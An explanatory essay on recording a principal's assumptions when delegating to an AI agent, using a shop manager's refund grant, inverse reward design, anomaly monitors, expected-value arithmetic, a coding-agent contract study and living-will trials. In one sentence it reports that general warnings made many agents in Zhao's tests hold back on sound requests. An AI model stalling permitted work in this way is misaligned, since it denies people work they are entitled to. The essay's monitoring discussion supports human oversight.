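$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{w} w^{\top} \phi(\xi)$$

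The robot now takes the long route to avoid the strange terrain. Because it avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad, it would take the same route if the terrain were a pot of gold, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

The tests used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that reasoned backwards from the proxy entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. This worked even when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. All the methods did much worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as a target.

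The designers in these tests were simulated too, and the method assumes their mistakes are random. The calculation is also slow because the robot must solve a planning problem for each proxy it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key improvement.

Later researchers took up that suggestion. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system asks the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the most informative comparisons. It did substantially better in new settings than the original method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate proxy for each setting, and the robot infers a common purpose behind them. In user studies, this was faster and easier than writing a single proxy to cover all the settings, and it gave better results. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement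 Learning* (2021) adds that such systems need better ways to explain their uncertainty to people.

The method depends on a link between the proxy and the environment where the agent works. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a case in which the proxy imperfectly reflects the designer's true wishes and is otherwise unrelated to that environment, so the agent can't assume that the proxy suits the conditions it faces.

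The manager could use this idea without the mathematics by attaching last year's refund log to the grant. The log contains about 1,500 requests, none of them for recalled goods. "Refund anyone with a receipt" and "Refund anyone with a receipt, except for recalled goods" would have led to the same decision on every request, so her writing the shorter rule is not evidence that she wants refunds on recalled goods. An agent that reasons this way would treat the question as open, even though nobody had thought of it in advance.

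The agent would still have to notice that the new requests differ from the old ones in a way that matters, since every request is new in some respect. If the log records customers' messages only as "damaged" or "unwanted", it won't show the recall, much as the lava was lost when software sorted the terrain.

### Substitutes and their false alarms

A small shop can approximate these methods with a recorded purpose, a catch-all clause or a snapshot of normal conditions.

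The manager's recorded purpose is partly to bring customers back, but checking refunds against that purpose is a poor way to detect problems. All 400 refunds seem to serve it. An ordinary refund to a customer who writes "I'm never shopping here again" seems to defeat it, so an agent that used the purpose as a test might hold that refund up.

A catch-all clause covers whatever the list has missed, but a reader may interpret it too narrowly or too broadly. Wirtz describes a New York skating rink's lease that excused delays caused by labour disputes, riots, war, bad weather "or other similar causes". An insurer declined to renew the tenant's liability cover, through no fault of the tenant, who couldn't find the required amount elsewhere. The court refused to apply the clause because losing insurance wasn't the same kind of event as those listed.

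"Tell Sam if anything unusual happens" has the opposite fault. A customer returning 11 identical mugs is unusual, and so is one who writes in verse. General warnings also made many of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests hold back on sound requests. The manager can borrow a better test from agency law:

> If something happens that would probably make me change these terms, hold the payments it affects and ask Sam. Examples are a bank error or a fire at the warehouse, but don't limit yourself to events like these. A request that is merely odd doesn't count.

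The last sentence should reduce false alarms, but the agent still has to guess what would change her mind. The clause works better alongside her other entries, because the reasons in them show the agent what she cares about.

With a snapshot, the manager saves a description of normal conditions, such as last year's log, and has a monitor report any large departure from it. Nobody has to imagine the possible changes in advance. The monitor could compare each product's share of returns, the average refund, the proportion of goods the shop resells and the words customers use. It would easily catch the main recall, and might catch the small one if it compares products separately.

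But the more it compares, the more often something will look strange by chance. Suppose it checks 20 independent quantities a week, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary week is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

and over the four weeks of her leave it is $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or about 55%. To bring the four-week figure down to 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%, and it would then miss smaller problems. She will do better to compare a handful of quantities that bear on who pays and how much, and to have the monitor send Sam a note about any others once a week.

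A snapshot also makes last year's problems part of the baseline. If the shop was already losing money to a scam, the monitor won't flag similar losses. It can miss slow changes too, particularly if each week's figures are added to the baseline.

The most predictable false alarms come from changes the manager has planned. If she has scheduled a sale for the third week, or the shop is about to switch to a new payment form, the monitor will report a departure from last year that she already expects. She should list these changes next to the snapshot. This list is much easier to write than a list of surprises, because she can copy most of it from her calendar.

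## Deciding how much to record

The manager could keep adding entries until it is time to leave. Each one takes a few minutes to write and may later cause a false alarm, and people read long lists less carefully. At some point, the drawbacks of adding another entry will outweigh its likely benefit.

### What one entry is worth

An entry pays off when an assumption fails and somebody notices in time who would otherwise have missed it. Its expected value is

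$$V = p \times (d_1 - d_0) \times L - c - f$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the assumption fails during the grant, $d_1$ is the chance that somebody notices the failure in time if there is an entry, and $d_0$ is the same chance without one. $L$ is the loss that noticing avoids, $c$ is the cost of the time it takes to get the entry from the principal, and $f$ is the expected cost of false alarms.

All the figures in the following example are invented. At the daily odds of 1 in 500 used earlier, the chance that a recall starts during the four weeks is about 5%. Without an entry, there might be a 30% chance that the agent or Sam notices in time. With one, the chance might be 80%, since the agent could still miss the notice. A medium-sized recall of 100 refunds at $200 each would cost $20,000. The entry then saves an average of

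$$0.05 \times (0.80 - 0.30) \times \$20{,}000 = \$500$$

If the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, an entry that takes her eight minutes costs $8. One false alarm in the four weeks, taking five minutes of Sam's time at the same rate, adds $5, so she spends about $13 to save $500.

Suppose she also considers recording the assumption that the return labels show the right address. It has a 1% chance of being false, and the loss would be $200 in courier fees. With the same improvement in detection, the entry would save an average of $1. Even if writing and confirming it takes only two minutes, it costs $2, so she should leave it out.

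She doesn't need precise estimates. The recall entry would be worth including even if the chance of a recall were only 1 in 700, so her 5% estimate could be far too high without changing the decision. If an entry's expected benefits and drawbacks are about equal, it hardly matters whether she includes it.

The improvement in detection, $d_1 - d_0$, is easier to overlook than the other terms. If recall notices go to an inbox that neither the agent nor the monitor can open, an entry about recalls does not improve detection but still costs $13. If a newer model would detect a surge in kettle refunds 70% of the time without the entry, the entry adds only 10 percentage points and is worth $100.

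Entries can also overlap. The manager has one about the number of requests for each product and another about the government's recall list, and both can reveal the same recall. If the first raises the chance of detecting it to 80% and the second raises that chance to 90%, the second is worth $100, though it might have been worth $500 alone.

The formula leaves out the chance that writing an entry prompts the manager to change the grant before she leaves.

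### How long the list should be

Suppose the manager ranks her possible entries by value. The best is worth $500, and each of the others is worth 70% as much as the one before it. If attention were unlimited, she could add all 11 entries that are worth more than the $13 each one costs.

But suppose that people give each entry less attention as the list grows, so that a list of $n$ entries keeps only a fraction $1/(1 + n/10)$ of its full value. A list of ten then keeps half. The total is

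$$T(n) = \frac{500 + 350 + 245 + \dots}{1 + n/10} = \frac{500\,(1 - 0.7^n)}{0.3\,(1 + n/10)}$$

where the sum in the middle has $n$ terms. One entry gives $455, five give $924, ten give $810 and 20 give $555. The peak is at five entries, and a list of 20 is worth less than a list of two.

The sixth entry, for example, adds about $53 after the discount, but it lowers the combined value of the other five by about $58 because they get less attention.

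The best length depends on how fast attention falls:

| Share of its value that a ten-entry list keeps | Best number of entries | Value of that list |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | $704 |
| 50%, as above | 5 | $924 |
| 67% | 7 | $1,133 |
| 83% | 9 | $1,355 |

These figures leave out the cost of writing the entries. At $13 per entry, the best lengths become four, five, six and seven entries. The best length also depends on how quickly the entries lose importance. If each were worth 0.9 times the one before, the best length in the 50% case would rise from five entries to 11, before writing costs. A longer list is therefore better for a grant with many assumptions of similar importance.

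No study seems to have measured this curve for assumption lists, so five is an illustration, not a recommendation. An organisation that makes many grants could estimate its own curve by planting a false entry in lists of 5, 10 and 20 and comparing how often people catch it.

The discount applies to people, and perhaps to an agent that has to keep the list in mind while it works, but not to a monitor, which can compare 25 numbers as reliably as five. The manager can therefore focus on a handful of entries that need judgement and leave others to software, as long as the software's false alarms don't overwhelm Sam.

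### What explicit terms cost a coding agent

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) measured how more explicit terms affect an agent's work. On a program of about 600 lines, agents did ten small jobs, such as fixing a sign-up form that rejected email addresses containing a plus sign. In one version, the agent received an ordinary request like one a colleague might write. In another, it received a contract with the same information under headings, including the objective, the files it could change, the tests to run and the evidence to return.

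The experiment had 64 runs, 60 of which formed 30 matched pairs. In the other four, the agent had a contract and also had to complete a fixed report template. These are the averages for the pairs:

| | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (units of text) the agent used | 20,087 | 22,690 (13% more) |
| Time per run | 33 seconds | 45 seconds (38% more) |
| Reviewers' rating of the evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
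| Length of the agent's report | 769 characters | 1,661 characters |

The contract improved the evidence in 22 of the 30 pairs and worsened it in none. It made no difference to correctness, because all 64 runs passed hidden tests and no agent changed a file it wasn't supposed to touch. The tasks were too easy to show whether a contract prevents mistakes.

The reviewers were language models from the same family as the agents. They didn't know which version they were rating, but a report that follows a template is easy to recognise. An AI assistant ran the study to Schmalbach's design and drafted the paper. Nobody measured how long a person would need to review the work, and reports twice as long may take more time to read.

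The contracts had no section for the principal's assumptions, so the study can't show whether recording them helps anyone notice a recall. It does suggest that the agent's extra work takes little time. A contract added 12 seconds to a run, whereas the manager's entry on recalls takes her eight minutes.

The study also shows that agents supply some information only if somebody asks for it. None of the 60 paired runs included a section on remaining risks, but all four runs that used the template did. If the manager wants to know which assumptions the agent checked, she should ask for that in the grant. Asking may help more with a cheaper, weaker model, since the contract raised the weaker model's evidence score by 1.00 point and the stronger model's by 0.75.

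### What living wills have shown

Medicine has much longer experience testing a similar practice, the living will, in which a person states in writing what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. Like the manager, the patient writes instructions for circumstances nobody can fully foresee, and won't be available to explain what the instructions meant.

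Relatives often guess wrong about which treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, found that surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them.

In the best-known trial, living wills did not help surrogates predict what patients would want. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports on 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had named, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. One group had no living will to consult. The others first read one that described either the patient's wishes in particular situations or the patient's values, and some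 also discussed it with the patient.

None of the four combinations significantly improved the predictions for any illness or treatment. When the patient hadn't written a living will before the study, discussion did make people feel that the surrogate understood them better. In a shop, a list could likewise reassure both the manager and Sam without improving anybody's decisions.

A related study suggests that a document helps some readers more than others. *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions* (Coppola, 2001) found that living wills didn't help patients' regular doctors predict their wishes. Hospital doctors who had never met the patients were the least accurate without a document, but improved in some scenarios when given one that described particular situations. An AI agent that has just started working for the shop is more like the hospital doctor than the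 spouse.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that public programmes to promote living wills have failed and should end. They list five conditions that living wills would have to meet, and find evidence against each:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People write one | About 18% of Americans had done so |
| They know what they will want | Nearly a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years |
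| They can express it | Early forms were too vague, and later ones asked about more than patients could understand |
| It reaches whoever decides | Of 182 hospital patients who had written one, only 16% had it in their medical chart |
| That person understands and follows it | In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with theirs |

Advocates of living wills began with general statements, which proved too vague, and then wrote detailed questionnaires, which proved too demanding. They next turned to a "values history", a statement of the patient's broad beliefs from which doctors were supposed to infer specific answers. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that anyone can draw useful conclusions from such statements. They see these repeated revisions as a sign that the task is impossible, because correcting one fault brings back another. The manager must also choose between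 general and detailed wording, but her task is easier because her list covers only four weeks and one kind of decision.

### Why a trial in Melbourne did better

Some programmes have succeeded. *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010) reported a trial with 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over in Melbourne. Half were offered conversations with a trained nurse or other health worker about their goals, their wishes and who should decide for them. Over the next six months, 56 of the 309 died.

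| | Offered conversations (29 deaths) | Usual care (27 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors knew the patient's wishes and followed them | 25 (86%) | 8 (30%) |
| Doctors knew the wishes but didn't follow them | 1 (3%) | 2 (7%) |
| Nobody knew the wishes | 3 (10%) | 17 (63%) |

In both groups, doctors nearly always followed wishes they knew about. The conversations helped mainly by making the wishes known.

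This is consistent with the trial reported by Ditto. In that trial, surrogates predicted about as well without the document as with it, so $d_1 - d_0$ was close to zero. In Melbourne, the corresponding figure rose from 30% to 86%. The trials also measured different things. A document may not improve a wife's guess about her husband's wishes, but a doctor who has never met him can still learn from it that he doesn't want to be resuscitated.

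Detering and colleagues credit the result to five features: trained staff led the conversations, the conversations focused on the patient's goals, relatives took part, staff filed the documents where doctors would see them, and the hospital taught its doctors about the programme. They note that four of these were missing from SUPPORT, a large American project in which a nurse passed patients' preferences on to their doctors. Fagerlin and Schneider report that SUPPORT made little difference despite its enormous resources.

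The Melbourne trial introduced all five features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also took place in a single hospital, and two of the researchers who designed it judged whether doctors had followed patients' wishes.

Later trials have been less encouraging. Malhotra (2024), in *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning*, cites a review in which many trials found no improvement in whether patients received the care they wanted. The exceptions involved patients close to death. Malhotra attributes the poor results to people's tendency to project their present feelings onto the future, which makes wishes recorded far in advance unreliable. The conversations in Melbourne took place at most six months before the deaths in the table, which left less time for wishes to change.

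The differences between these results suggest several conditions under which a record is more likely to help:

| What seems to matter | In medicine | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The reader doesn't already know what it says | Hospital doctors improved where spouses didn't | Leave out what the agent or Sam already knows |
| It is in front of whoever decides | Staff filed it prominently and told the doctors | Show it on the approval screen and send it to Sam |
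| The decision is close | Planning helped people near death | Write the list just before the leave and not months ahead |
| People discussed it | The Melbourne conversations lasted a median of 60 minutes | Spend a few minutes on questions instead of only ticking boxes |

The last row is the least certain, because discussion didn't help in the trial reported by Ditto. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* describes a small Portuguese trial with 58 pairs. Agreement improved on eight of 12 questions after a doctor led a discussion of the document and on three without one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

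When a patient is unconscious in hospital, everyone knows that somebody has to decide about treatment, and a living will is supposed to supply the answer. In the week of the recall, nobody may realise that there is anything to decide, because each refund follows the rules. Most entries in the manager's record only need to show that a decision is needed. The medical trials don't test whether a record does that, so they are weak evidence against an entry such as "at most eight requests for one product". They are better evidence about the manager's statement of intent, which has to help the agent or Sam decide what to do next.

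Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that patients appoint someone to decide for them instead of writing instructions, because that person will know more when the decision comes up than the patient can know in advance. The manager can likewise give Sam the authority to settle unusual cases. This could save her from writing a detailed response for every failed assumption, but she still needs the alarms, because Sam can't decide about a recall he hasn't heard of.

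### A rule for nothing, a few entries or a full record

The manager won't work through the formula every time she gives an agent a task, but she can estimate the result from four features of the grant.

The **stakes** determine how much is lost if an assumption fails. If at most $200 is at risk and detection improves by the same 50 percentage points as before, even an assumption with a 10% chance of failing justifies only $10 of effort.

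**Reversibility** reduces the loss. If someone notices the problem in time and can undo the agent's work, the principal loses only the time and money spent undoing it.

A longer **duration** raises the chance of failure. Under the invented odds above, the recall entry saves $500 over four weeks, about $20 over a day, and less than $1 over an hour.

**Reachability** affects what happens without a record. A principal who is watching the work will probably notice 400 refunds herself. But being available by phone isn't enough, because somebody first has to realise there is a reason to call her.

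| | Record nothing | Record a few entries | Make a full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Up to a few hundred dollars | Thousands of dollars | Injury, or a loss the principal couldn't absorb |
| Reversibility | Anyone can undo the work cheaply | Somebody can undo it for a limited time | Nobody can undo it |
| Duration | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks | Months, or no end date |
| Reachability | The principal is watching | Someone can answer within hours | Possibly nobody can answer |

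The boundaries are a matter of judgement. When the rows suggest different amounts of recording, the principal should first consider the worst irreversible outcome. For example, an agent might email a price list to 20,000 customers in only ten minutes, with the manager watching, but nobody can unsend the emails. The manager should record an assumption such as "These are the final prices for spring". An agent that labels the shop's photographs for a year needs no record if the originals are safe and a wrong label does no harm.

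The manager's four-week grant belongs in the middle column. The terms allow large payments, but Sam can stop most of them before the bank sends them overnight, and he answers within hours. The manager might record four to seven entries, starting with the recall list, the number of requests for each product and Sam's availability.

A full record would suit an agent that orders a hospital's oxygen. The record should cover all six headings of the checklist, with an indicator and a fallback for each entry, and someone outside the project should check it for gaps.

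When the stakes are high, telling the agent to ask about anything doubtful is a poor substitute for recording assumptions. In Yan's experiment, people who planned to be asked often approved actions they didn't want when the question came. Shortening the grant or adding a weekly ceiling on refunds may be less work than writing more entries.

### Reusing a record

The manager will go on leave again, and reusing the list would save most of the writing. If an entry takes eight minutes to write but only two to review, the time spent on it costs $8 for the first leave and $2 for each later one. Some entries that weren't worth writing for a single leave may be worth writing for several.

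Software developers already reuse written guidance in this way. Many projects contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and explains how to work on it. Coding agents read this file before every task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects with developer-written context files, and on 300 tasks from 11 popular projects without them. They also had the agents generate their own context files.

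On average, the files raised the cost of a task by more than 20%. Agents solved 2.4% more tasks with the developers' files, a difference that could be due to chance, and slightly fewer with the generated files. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more. This extra work accounts for much of the added cost. General overviews of a project, though popular, didn't help. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

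*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness on three Python projects, although it couldn't rule out a gain of less than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Supplying the context selectively did reduce unnecessary test runs, so well-chosen context can save work even when it doesn't improve correctness.

These studies suggest that a standing list uses resources every time the agent reads it, and that an agent's unedited draft makes a poor standing list. They don't show that reused assumptions are useless, because context files mostly tell an agent how to do its work and the studies scored the code with tests. As with AGNI, a recall wouldn't change the result of such a test.

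A reused entry can also go out of date. Sam may have changed jobs, the shop may now get 45 requests a week, or a supplier may have moved its safety notices to another website. If each of five entries has a 5% chance of becoming outdated in any month, the chance that all five are still right after six months is only

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$$

Some outdated entries do more damage than missing ones. If the record still lists Sam as answering within four hours but he left in March, the agent will hold payments while it waits for his reply. Other outdated entries can hide problems. If the manager raised a kettle's limit to 40 requests a week because it sold so well one winter, keeping that limit would conceal a recall in the spring.

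She can reduce this risk by reusing the questions but not the answers. The agent can refresh the weekly figures from the sales records, and the form can leave blank anything only she knows, such as who is in charge. Each entry should show when somebody last confirmed it. She should also ask what has changed since the previous grant, because a list from February won't cover the children's car seats she has since begun selling.

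The list will grow if she adds something after every mishap and never removes anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing each permanent rule in a context file separately to see whether it improves results enough to justify keeping it. Counting alarms isn't a fair test of an assumption about a rare event. An assumption with a 5% chance of failing during each grant has a 60% chance of holding through ten grants, so ten leaves without an alarm wouldn't show that the recall entry is useless.

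The manager can instead repeat the trial run on last month's requests with 20 invented kettle returns added. If the agent refunds them all, she should rewrite the entry or connect a better source. If it holds the ninth refund, she can run the same test without the entry. If the agent still stops at about the same point, it no longer needs the entry.
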